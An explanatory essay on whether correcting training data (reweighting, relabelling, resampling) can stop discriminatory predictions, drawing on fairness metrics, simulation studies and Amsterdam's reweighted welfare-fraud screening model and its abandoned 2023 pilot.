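# Can correcting the training data stop discrimination when a model is used in an unequal society?

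## What correcting a dataset means, and what it is meant to correct

Dataset-level mitigation means changing a machine-learning model's training examples, their labels or their weights so that the model treats groups of people more alike. It belongs to the field of algorithmic fairness, which studies how lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies use statistical predictions to make decisions about individuals. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) counts hundreds of methods for reducing bias proposed over some fifteen years. It also repeats a warning from 2019 about the "portability trap", in which a method that suits one task and institution may be wrong for another.

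### From past cases to a decision

Most of the models concerned are classifiers, which sort cases into classes, such as applicants who would do a job well and applicants who would not. To build one, a developer collects past cases. Each case has features, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as schooling and earlier jobs, and a label, which is the recorded answer the model is meant to predict. For a hiring model, the label might be a manager's rating after the first year. Training searches for the settings that make the model's predictions fit the labels best on average. The developer then tests the model on cases held back from training. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, add that the people a model is used on may not resemble the people in its data.

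For a new applicant with features *v*, the model produces a score *s(v)* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the true answer is positive. Someone must still choose a threshold *c*, so that applicants with *s(v)* ≥ *c* are hired and the rest are rejected. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, say that for one threshold for everybody to be the best rule, the score must be close to the true probability and a given mistake must do the same harm whoever suffers it. They doubt the second condition, because being denied a loan for an education can change a person's life in a way that being denied one for a holiday home does not.

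### One table, several verdicts

Suppose that a firm hires maintenance technicians and gets 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. It hires everyone whose score reaches the threshold. Suppose also that somebody knows how all 200 would perform. A confusion matrix sets the decisions against the true answers (the figures are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, hired (true positives) | 48 | 24 |
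| Suitable, rejected (false negatives) | 12 | 16 |
| Unsuitable, hired (false positives) | 12 | 6 |
| Unsuitable, rejected (true negatives) | 28 | 54 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's predictions or errors between groups. These are the quantities that such metrics compare:

| Quantity | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: suitable people as a share of the group | 60/100 = 60% | 40/100 = 40% |
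| Positive predictions as a share of the group | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% |
| True positive rate: share of suitable people hired | 48/60 = 80% | 24/40 = 60% |
| False positive rate: share of unsuitable people hired | 12/40 = 30% | 6/60 = 10% |
| False positive share: wrongly hired people as a share of the group | 12/100 = 12% | 6/100 = 6% |
| False discovery rate: share of hired people who are unsuitable | 12/60 = 20% | 6/30 = 20% |

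Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same share of each group to receive the positive prediction. At the firm, these shares differ by 30 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which differ by 20 points. The false discovery rates are equal, so an auditor who checked only those would find nothing wrong. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, since the model is right about 76 people in group A and 78 in group B. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all these criteria at once, so somebody has to choose among them.

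The meaning of a gap between groups depends on what the prediction triggers. A false positive at this firm is a person who gets a job and does it badly. In a fraud check, it is an innocent person under investigation, and the group with the higher false positive rate is the one with reason to complain. A gap can also close without helping anyone, which critics call levelling down. If the firm turned away another 12 suitable applicants from group A, both groups would have a true positive rate of 60%, but group B would have gained nothing.

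### The people missing from the record

No real employer could complete that table, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. The rows for false negatives and true negatives stay empty. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for people who received a certain decision. A court learns whether a defendant offends before trial only if a judge releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

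Even without outcomes for rejected applicants, the firm can compute demographic parity, the false positive share and the false discovery rate, because these need only the outcomes of the people it hired and the size of each group. Equal opportunity and the false positive rate also depend on how the rejected applicants would have performed, which the firm can only guess. Ordinary testing does not reveal this problem because a benchmark built from records like the firm's measures error only among the people whom earlier decisions let in, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out.

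Training can also go badly wrong, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows with a deliberately small example. Nine in ten people have a feature value of −1, one in ten has +1, and everyone's true outcome is positive. The model has one adjustable number, which cannot fall below zero. Raising it increases the scores of the +1 people and lowers those of the −1 people. When everyone's outcome is known, training sets the number to zero, which treats both groups alike. But if the institution starts with any value above zero, it accepts only the +1 people and sees only their successes, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum. The −1 people, all of whom would have succeeded, then get the lowest score the model can give.

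A developer who has no outcomes for some type of applicant can extrapolate from the types that the institution accepted, or assume that the earlier rejections were right. Mitchell and colleagues consider that assumption convenient but unlikely to hold, and warn that models often extrapolate badly. Giving some examples more weight does not solve this by itself, because missing examples cannot be reweighted.

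### Where a developer can intervene

*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) sorts 33 methods by whether they act on the training data, the training algorithm or the outputs.

Dataset-level methods change the training data by collecting more examples from one group, dropping some examples, altering labels, or reweighting. Reweighting gives examples unequal weight so that group and label become statistically independent. These methods work with almost any learning algorithm, and a developer can apply them without access to the model. Some researchers object that they are intrusive because they change the recorded data.

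A developer can instead leave the data alone and change the training objective, for example by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between groups. The third option is to adjust the outputs of a finished model. The firm could lower the threshold for group B until it hired eight more suitable applicants, which would raise that group's true positive rate to 32/40, or 80%, the same as group A's. It would probably also hire more unsuitable applicants. Neither approach is dataset-level mitigation, although both may be used to improve the same metric.

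Most of the evidence for these methods comes from stored data. In the survey by Waller and colleagues, 32 methods had been tested on the same extract from the 1994 US census. Such a test can show that a metric improved on old records, but it doesn't involve real decisions, such as who gets or loses a job.

### Three causes of the same gap

Whether changing the data is the right remedy depends on why the groups differ in it. Suresh and Guttag tell a story of two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses too many smiling women, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague finds that his model for rating job candidates seldom judges women suitable. He also collects more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve, because the labels come from human assessors who rated women lower, and new labels from the same assessors repeat the error.

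The maintenance firm hires 60 of every 100 applicants from group A and 30 of every 100 from group B. At least three different histories could have produced these figures.

The record may be wrong about group B. Suppose that 60 of its 100 applicants would do the job well, as in group A, but managers underrate technicians from group B, so only 40 are recorded as suitable. The manager's rating is a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of what the firm wants to know. Errors in it distort both the model and the fairness metric. If the firm rejects all 20 misjudged people, it hires 24 of the 60 suitable applicants from group B, a true positive rate of 40%, while the rate calculated from the record is 60%. Better labels would help both the firm and the applicants, and this is the most obvious case for correcting a dataset.

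The record may also be accurate and the circumstances unjust. Suppose that only 40 of the 100 could do the work, because the one college that teaches the trade turned away students from group B for years. Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" for a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, and "societal bias" for accurate data about a world with objectionable arrangements. If the firm marks 20 unsuitable people as suitable, it is adopting a policy of hiring more people from group B rather than correcting an error. That may be a good policy, but the people hired will still lack the training. A paid apprenticeship would address that, but a model that can only recommend hiring or rejection cannot recommend one. Fairness metrics compare how decisions affect different groups, but don't measure whether the available decisions are the right ones.

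Even accurate evidence may raise a separate fairness concern in such a world. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a camera system that reports a crime in progress with an algorithm that forecasts crime from historical patterns. It argues that the forecasting data are evidence only because the world is structurally unjust, whereas the camera's report would be evidence in any world. At the firm, a repair test is like the camera's report, while a home address that predicts poor performance only because of the college's old admissions policy is like the forecast.

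In the last history, the scores are accurate for everyone, but branch managers hire applicants from group A at 0.5 and require 0.7 from group B. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe the whole decision system, since a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it. They conclude that developers can secure fair decisions by changing the data or the training objective only if whoever receives the score follows a rule fixed in advance, and many decision-makers don't. At this firm, new training data would not change the managers' double standard.

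Harsher use is the easiest of the three to detect if the firm keeps the scores, because it can compare what happened to applicants from the two groups who scored the same. Without the scores, the evidence soon disappears. If the firm trains its next model to predict who got hired, the labels will include the managers' double standard, so unequal use will have become a wrong record.

Telling a wrong record from unjust circumstances is harder, because the data do not include the true trait, how well each person would do the job. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) concludes that developers have to make an assumption about it. They may assume that the record measures the trait accurately, which the paper calls "what you see is what you get". Or they may assume "we're all equal", meaning that the groups do not differ in the trait and any recorded difference comes from faulty measurement.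 *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) illustrates the choice with reoffending. If police arrest one group more often for the same crime, arrest records will show a difference even if the two groups reoffend equally, and the records alone cannot show whether they do. Outside evidence, such as a blind repair test at the firm, can reduce the uncertainty. A developer who reweights the data without such evidence is acting on one of these assumptions, even if unknowingly.

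### Discrimination, structural injustice and two simple answers

Direct discrimination is disadvantaging people because the decision-maker takes them to have some trait, as when a manager asks more of an applicant because the applicant is from group B. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a rule that does not mention the trait burdens people who have it more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma where fewer Black than white people have finished high school. Intention does not distinguish the two kinds, since unconscious bias can produce direct discrimination and someone who intends to discriminate can use a neutral rule to do it.

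Structural injustice is disadvantage that many institutions and practices produce together, even if no one intends it. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes a whole causal chain that can generate injustice even though nobody in it is to blame or liable.

The law covers some forms of discrimination better than others. *Towards a Conception of Systemic Discrimination* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, says that most countries' discrimination laws target individual acts and individual perpetrators. In the United States, even the rules on indirect discrimination, known as disparate impact, are in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. The opinion does not change the underlying statute or end private claims, according to the National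 Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

A model's deployment context is the institution, people, rules and social conditions in which its output has effect. The question is whether correcting the training data can prevent discrimination when that context is unequal. In places, European law comes close to the simple answer that clean data gives fair results. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the data provision of the EU's AI Act, requires the data behind high-risk systems to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and requires developers to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination. The preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, connects good data with the aim that a system should not become "a source of discrimination". The Act goes beyond that answer, though, because Article 10 also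 requires data to reflect the setting in which the system will operate.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that the usual fairness methods examine isolated decision points and so cannot represent injustices whose causes lie elsewhere. This is the best support for the view that debiasing is useless, but it is a reason to widen the analysis and does not show that correcting a label never helps anyone.

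Both answers can be tested. The first is wrong if an institution using a model trained on accurate and balanced data still treats one group worse. The second is wrong if changing only the data reduces wrongful rejections or needless investigations of real people.

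## Simulated data: when reweighting works and when it moves the errors

In a simulation, unlike with stored records, the researcher knows the true answers. She generates a population, corrupts its data in a known way, trains a model on the corrupted data and compares the predictions with the true answers.

### How the weights work

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every training example the weight

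P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of the data that a combination of group and label would make up if group and label were independent. The denominator is the combination's actual share. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 past applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. If 400 applicants in A and 60 in B have a positive label, then 46% of all applicants have one.

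| Examples | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 400 | 0.80 × 0.46 / 0.40 = 0.92 | 368 |
| A, negative | 400 | 0.80 × 0.54 / 0.40 = 1.08 | 432 |
| B, positive | 60 | 0.20 × 0.46 / 0.06 = 1.53 | 92 |
| B, negative | 140 | 0.20 × 0.54 / 0.14 = 0.77 | 108 |

Both groups are now 46% positive (368 of 800 and 92 of 200), and no label has changed. In training, misclassifying a positive example from group B counts about twice as much as misclassifying a negative one.

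Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, also gives both groups a 46% positive rate, by changing 32 of B's negatives to positives and 32 of A's positives to negatives. A preliminary model ranks the examples, and the developer relabels those closest to the borderline. Resampling repeats some examples and drops others until A has 368 positives and 432 negatives, and B has 92 positives and 108 negatives. On census records, with high income as the label and sex as the group, resampling near the borderline cut a decision tree's gap in positive predictions from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Deleting the sex column did not narrow the gap, because other columns carried the same information.

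The formula contains only counts, so it gives the same weights whether group B's lower rate is a recording error or a real effect of disadvantage. Kamiran and Calders consider both situations. One of their examples is an employment bureau whose records favour white men for board jobs, and another is a bank for which ethnicity does predict whether a borrower's family could help with repayments. They want the gap removed in both cases, on legal and ethical grounds, and they decline to guess which labels are wrong. Those grounds are a reason to want equal predictions, but they don't make the new predictions more accurate.

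Balanced data do not guarantee balanced predictions. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) confirms that reweighting brings the gap between groups in the dataset to exactly zero, but the effect on a trained model varies. In *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023), Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues tested five kinds of model on census and criminal-justice data. Reweighting had a clear effect on decision trees and mostly slight effects on the rest. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), which adds known biases to artificial data, reweighting made most results a little fairer, but models trained once on a fixed dataset predicted less well.

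The benchmarks disagree on which metric reweighting improves. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which used synthetic data designed to protect privacy, found gains mostly in demographic parity and few in error rates, as one would expect from a formula that balances label shares without accounting for errors. In the decision trees tested by Hastings Blow and colleagues, reweighting closed the gaps in error rates but left a gap in positive predictions.

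### When the record is wrong

Reweighting can fully correct a model if the training data contain the right kind of errors. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this for an idealised case in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They assume that each group has a best possible rule for separating positives from negatives using the available features. Each rule classifies the same share *p* of its group as positive and is wrong about the same share *η*. The two groups therefore have equal true base rates, which is a form of the assumption that "we're all equal". Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this assumption won't hold everywhere, but cite evidence that it holds for some offences.

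The record of group A is correct. The record of group B can go wrong in two ways:

- Under-representation: a positive example stays in the data only with probability *β*.
- Labelling bias: a positive example gets a negative label with probability *ν*.

In the most general version, both happen, and some of B's negatives may also be missing. Blum and Stangl then ask whether training on an unlimited amount of this damaged data produces the best rule for the real population.

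| Method | Missing positives | Mislabelled positives | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal opportunity | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
| Equalized odds | Yes, within limits | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

All of these methods except reweighting constrain training. The algorithm searches for the model with the fewest errors among those that meet the fairness criterion on the damaged record. Equalized odds means that groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

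Demographic parity fails even in simple cases. Suppose half of each group is suitable, but half of B's suitable people are missing from the record. A perfect model would accept half of the recorded people in A and only a third of those in B, which violates demographic parity. Reweighting avoids this problem because it compensates for the missing people before training. Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong, because a perfect model accepts people in B whom the record wrongly lists as unsuitable. These acceptances look like false positives, and they occur only in B.

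Unlike Kamiran and Calders's reweighting, Blum and Stangl's leaves group A alone and raises the weight of B's positives until B's positive rate matches A's. Among the 1,000 applicants, this would raise B's rate to 50%, whereas Kamiran and Calders's formula would bring both groups to 46%. If the true base rates are equal and A's record is correct, 50% is the right figure and 46% is too low.

A numerical example illustrates the failure in the last column. Group B has 240 people, of whom 60 are suitable (*p* = 1/4), and the features identify the suitable people perfectly (*η* = 0). Managers record half of the suitable people as unsuitable, and two thirds of the unsuitable people drop out of the data. This leaves 30 suitable people who are correctly labelled, 30 suitable people who are mislabelled and 60 unsuitable people.

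In group B, 30 of 120 people have positive labels, the same 25% share as in group A, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. A perfect model would accept 60 people in group B, but 30 of them have negative labels, so accepting all 60 produces 30 apparent errors. Rejecting everybody in the group also produces 30, so training does not favour the perfect model. If managers mislabelled one more of the 60 as negative, rejecting everybody would produce 29 apparent errors and the perfect model 31. An auditor who compared the groups' label shares would still find almost nothing to correct, and reweighting would give B's positives less than 5% extra weight, too little to reverse the result.

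Equal opportunity works here because it concerns only people with a positive label. In this example, the labelling mistakes affect suitable people at random, so the 30 suitable people in group B who are labelled correctly are a fair sample of all 60. The perfect model meets the constraint because it accepts everyone with a positive label in both groups. A model that rejects everybody in B can meet it only by rejecting everybody in group A too. Because the labels in A are correct, this adds 60 errors if A also has 240 people.

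In general, equal opportunity stops training from rejecting everybody as long as

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β*₊(1 − 2*ν*) − *ηβ*₋] > 0

Here *r* is B's share of the population, and *β*₊ and *β*₋ are the probabilities that a positive and a negative example from B stay in the data. The first term reflects the error added by rejecting everybody in A. The second reflects the apparent error added by doing so in B, and it turns negative when the damage is heavy. A similar inequality rules out accepting everybody. Both inequalities hold regardless of the damage if B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time. So changing the training objective can fully correct the problem even where balancing the data does nothing.

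The proof applies only with a lot of data and the right kind of errors. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated missing positives and applied an equalized-odds constraint to a model with only seven adjustable numbers. On average, its predictions matched those of the best rule for 84% of people with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. On the smaller datasets, when few positives were missing, the uncorrected model often did as well as the corrected one or better.

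Akpinar and colleagues then dropped the assumption of equal base rates. When the best rule accepted 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority, the corrected model agreed with it for only 42% of the minority, which is worse than tossing a coin. This happened because the best rule's true positive rate depends on the base rate. At the error level in this simulation (*η* = 0.4), that rate is 60% in the minority and 86% in the majority, so any constraint that requires equal true positive rates, including equal opportunity, excludes the best rule.

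The direction of the recording errors also matters. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) describes two identical groups in which half of the people are truly positive. Group A's labels are correct, but in group B 70% of the true negatives have a positive label. Arrest records that count innocent people as offenders contain errors of this kind. Out of 400 people in B, 340 have a positive label but only 200 are truly positive. A perfect model therefore seems to find 100% of the positives in A and only 59% in B, so it is ruled out by equal opportunity, which requires the two rates to match.

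To see how much harm this can do, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels at random in the census income data. They then trained one model without constraints and another that had to have equal true positive rates for women and men. The constraint narrowed the gap in those rates from 4.7 points to 1.8. It also raised the false positive rate among men, whose labels had not been changed, from 47% to 84% and cut accuracy for them from 80% to 73%.

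A metric computed from such a record can also mislead. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a quarter of B's labels are wrong, and the recorded true positive rate is 50% in both groups while the real rates are 50% in A and 67% in B. Their corrected versions of the training objective and the constraint need estimates of how often the labels are wrong in each group.

### When the record is right

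In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center simulated the opposite situation, in which patients' labels were accurate, so any difference between the groups was real and there was nothing to correct. One group made up either 20% or 50% of the patients, and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the other group. For each of the six combinations, the researchers generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 patients and trained six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights.

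Where the condition was equally common in both groups, the weights made almost no difference. Elsewhere they did what users hope for: they roughly halved the gap in positive predictions and narrowed the gap in missed cases, meaning the share of ill patients whom the model fails to flag. But part of the narrowing was levelling down, since the model missed more patients in the group where the condition was more common. How much more depended on that group's size. These are the results for logistic regression:

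| Size of the group with more cases | Rise in its missed-case rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowing due to levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| Half | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| Majority (80%) | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

For the minority, the rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. It rose for all six classifiers, by between 3.9 and 6.2 points. Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point in every case, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the fairness gap would have seen an improvement with no drawback. The decision tree did even worse. It had missed minority and majority patients at almost the same rate before reweighting, but afterwards its miss rate was 4.3 points higher for the minority.

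Small groups suffer more because the weights pull every group towards the overall rate, which depends mostly on the large group. Ionescu and colleagues show that, for a correctly specified logistic regression that knows each person's group, reweighting multiplies each person's estimated odds by the overall odds of a positive label divided by the odds in their group. For the 1,000 applicants, this multiplies the odds of everyone in group B by 1.99 and of everyone in group A by 0.85. An applicant from B with an estimated chance of 40% rises to 57%, and one from A with 52% falls to 48%. At a threshold of 50%, both decisions change. If managers had underrated group B, the change for the applicant from B may correct a wrongful rejection. If the record was accurate, both changes make a mistake more likely.

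In the simulations, reweighting also helped a minority with fewer cases. When 7% of the minority had the condition, reweighting cut the minority's missed-case rate by 11.2 percentage points and raised the majority's by 2.0. A hospital might accept that trade-off, even with accurate labels, if a missed case is much worse than a false alarm.

Whether a real dataset resembles this simulation depends on how people got their labels. Ionescu and colleagues use the example of postpartum depression. If the illness is more common in a minority and doctors record it properly, reweighting will make the model miss cases. But if doctors screen minority mothers less often, the records will contain too few cases among them, and the same formula will raise their predicted risk and correct part of the error. In the simulation, the other patient features were unrelated to group membership. In clinical data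 they are usually related to it, so the weights may have a different effect.

### When past decisions chose the examples

In all these simulations the researcher decides how the record is damaged, but in many institutions the damage comes from earlier decisions about whom to hire, search or investigate. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias, contrary to the usual view that it will repeat it.

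Return to the firm that hires technicians, and consider applicants from both groups with identical written applications. The interview, which leaves no trace in the data, shows a third of each group to be strong, a third middling and a third weak, with chances of success of 90%, 60% and 30%. The average is 60% in both groups. A manager hires strong and middling applicants from group A but only strong ones from group B. What a model learns from these decisions depends on what the developer trains it to predict (the figures are invented):

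| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, among people hired | 75% | 90% |
| Being hired, among all applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Being hired and succeeding, among all applicants | 50% | 30% |

In the first row, the manager's double standard makes the model favour group B, because the few people hired from B were exceptionally good in ways the data do not show. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It requires selective labels, a decision-maker who holds one group to a different standard, and information that the decision-maker uses but the developer lacks. In the other two rows, the model repeats the manager's bias. The situation in the third row arises whenever a developer counts everyone the firm rejected as a failure.

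The same logic applies to police searches. Officers who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, so a model trained on the results will rate Black pedestrians as less risky than it would if the officers had been fair. Rambachan and Roth tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which contain more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as the information missing from the data, then selectively deleted searches to imitate officers with more or less bias. As the simulated bias grew, models that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while models that predicted whether a pedestrian would be searched placed more there.

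The simulation adds bias to data on real searches, so it does not measure how actual police bias affected any model. It also assumes that search outcomes are recorded honestly, and the result would not hold if evidence were fabricated. A model can also reverse the bias and still be inaccurate. At the firm, for example, the model overestimates group B by 30 points and group A by 15. If the law forbids using the group as a feature, the effect can be in either direction, depending on how well the other features predict group membership.

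Bias reversal also changes what reweighting does. Suppose 300 people from each group applied to the firm. It hired 200 from A, of whom 150 succeeded, and 100 from B, of whom 90 succeeded. The overall success rate is 80%, so the formula gives B's successes a weight of 0.89 and its failures a weight of 2. A developer who reweights these data because the manager was unfair to group B will lower that group's scores, which is not what the developer expected. The change is still right, because the groups are equally able and it brings their scores together. With search records, where the group that police search too readily has the lower success rate, the same formula would raise that group's predicted risk. Records of past welfare investigations, such as those used to train the reweighted model that Amsterdam tried out, can have the same problem.

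## Amsterdam's welfare check: a reweighted model in real use

Amsterdam is one of the few places where officials corrected a model's training data, used the model on real people and let outsiders examine the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out that such evidence is scarce. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, screened applications for welfare benefits. In tests, the original version wrongly flagged a disproportionate number of migrants, and reweighting the training data almost removed the disparity. In a 2023 pilot, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners, and the city abandoned it.

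Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The city gave them its code and documentation for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for each group.

### What the city built

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each application for benefits and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay money that the applicant badly needs. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a Pulitzer Center feature that Lighthouse produced with MIT Technology Review and the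 newspaper Trouw.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and show less bias than its caseworkers. It also wanted to spare residents debt, because those who receive too much welfare have to repay the excess. According to one internal forecast, the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

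Amsterdam officials had recent failures to learn from. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam had scored welfare recipients with a model that used 315 variables, including neighbourhood, enrolment in language courses and several facts about motherhood. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that anyone who compared that list with the history of Dutch welfare policy could have foreseen the bias against migrant mothers. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested the model for such bias.

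Amsterdam used only 15 features, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see which features raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 were sent for further checks. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system, one employee then decided whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third ruled on the benefit.

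The training data were 3,400 past investigations, and they had three weaknesses. Only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate had labels. The city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the examples carried that label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants.

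### Four measures of the original model

In 2022 the city ran the original model on about eleven months of recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated those that it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse gives these results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
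| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, and differing base rates explain that exception. The percentages imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch were recorded as worth investigating, so a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more often right. Even so, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. Measured by false positive share, the model also treated men 14% worse than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as badly as those with a Western one.

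The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it believed that needless investigations do harm and that all groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it said measured the model's efficiency and ignored the overall effect on vulnerable groups. But the false positive share is a percentage of the whole group, including people the city had good reason to investigate, so equalising it can leave blameless people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in another. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group in this test, it would have flagged 26% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 35% of the blameless non-Dutch ones.

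The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model and were more likely to investigate women and Dutch citizens without cause. The bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe would produce this pattern. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants and women on weaker suspicion, a model trained on the results would rate both groups as low risks. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Amsterdam data. If it is right, the bias the city was correcting in the model came from the opposite bias among its own staff.

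### What reweighting changed before the pilot

The team knew that the project could not continue with a biased model, so it reweighted the training data. Among past cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases, it did the opposite. It did not try to correct for other characteristics.

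Reweighting made the chosen measure, the false positive share, almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city told the public in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

Parenthood was not one of the characteristics the city had checked. Lighthouse found that the original model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and that reweighting widened the difference. Nationality was not a feature, so reweighting could work only by changing how much assets, addresses and the other features counted for every applicant. This could help or hurt any group whose circumstances resembled those of a particular nationality.

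The gap in false discovery rates also grew substantially. Lighthouse calls such a result mathematically guaranteed whenever base rates differ, and compares it to a game of whack-a-mole in which less bias on one measure always means more on another. That overstates the theorem, which says only that an imperfect model cannot make all the measures equal at once. It does not prevent all the gaps from narrowing together. The first two columns below round the original model's results to 100 people in each group, and the last two describe an invented model with better information:

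| | Original, Dutch | Original, non-Dutch | Better informed, Dutch | Better informed, non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 21 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Wrongly flagged | 14 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| All flagged | 35% | 53% | 36% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 45% | 11% | 18% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 34% | 17% | 17% |

Every gap shrinks and neither group is worse off, though the false positive rates still differ, as the theorem requires. Reweighting is less able to produce such a result because it adds no information about anybody. But Amsterdam's trade-off came from applying this correction to these data and was not mathematically inevitable.

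### The pilot

According to Lighthouse, the model screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023 (April to July, according to the register), and its flags could now lead to real investigations. It screened nearly 1,600 applications.

The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, not fewer as the city had expected, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others asked for about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced he was ending the experiment. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

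### Why did the gap reverse?

No one has established the cause. Calling the change a "reversal" makes it sound larger than it was, because that means comparing the original model's results on earlier applicants with the reweighted model's results in the pilot. Reweighting had already brought the nationality gap close to zero, so an explanation only has to account for the shift from near equality to a gap against Dutch applicants.

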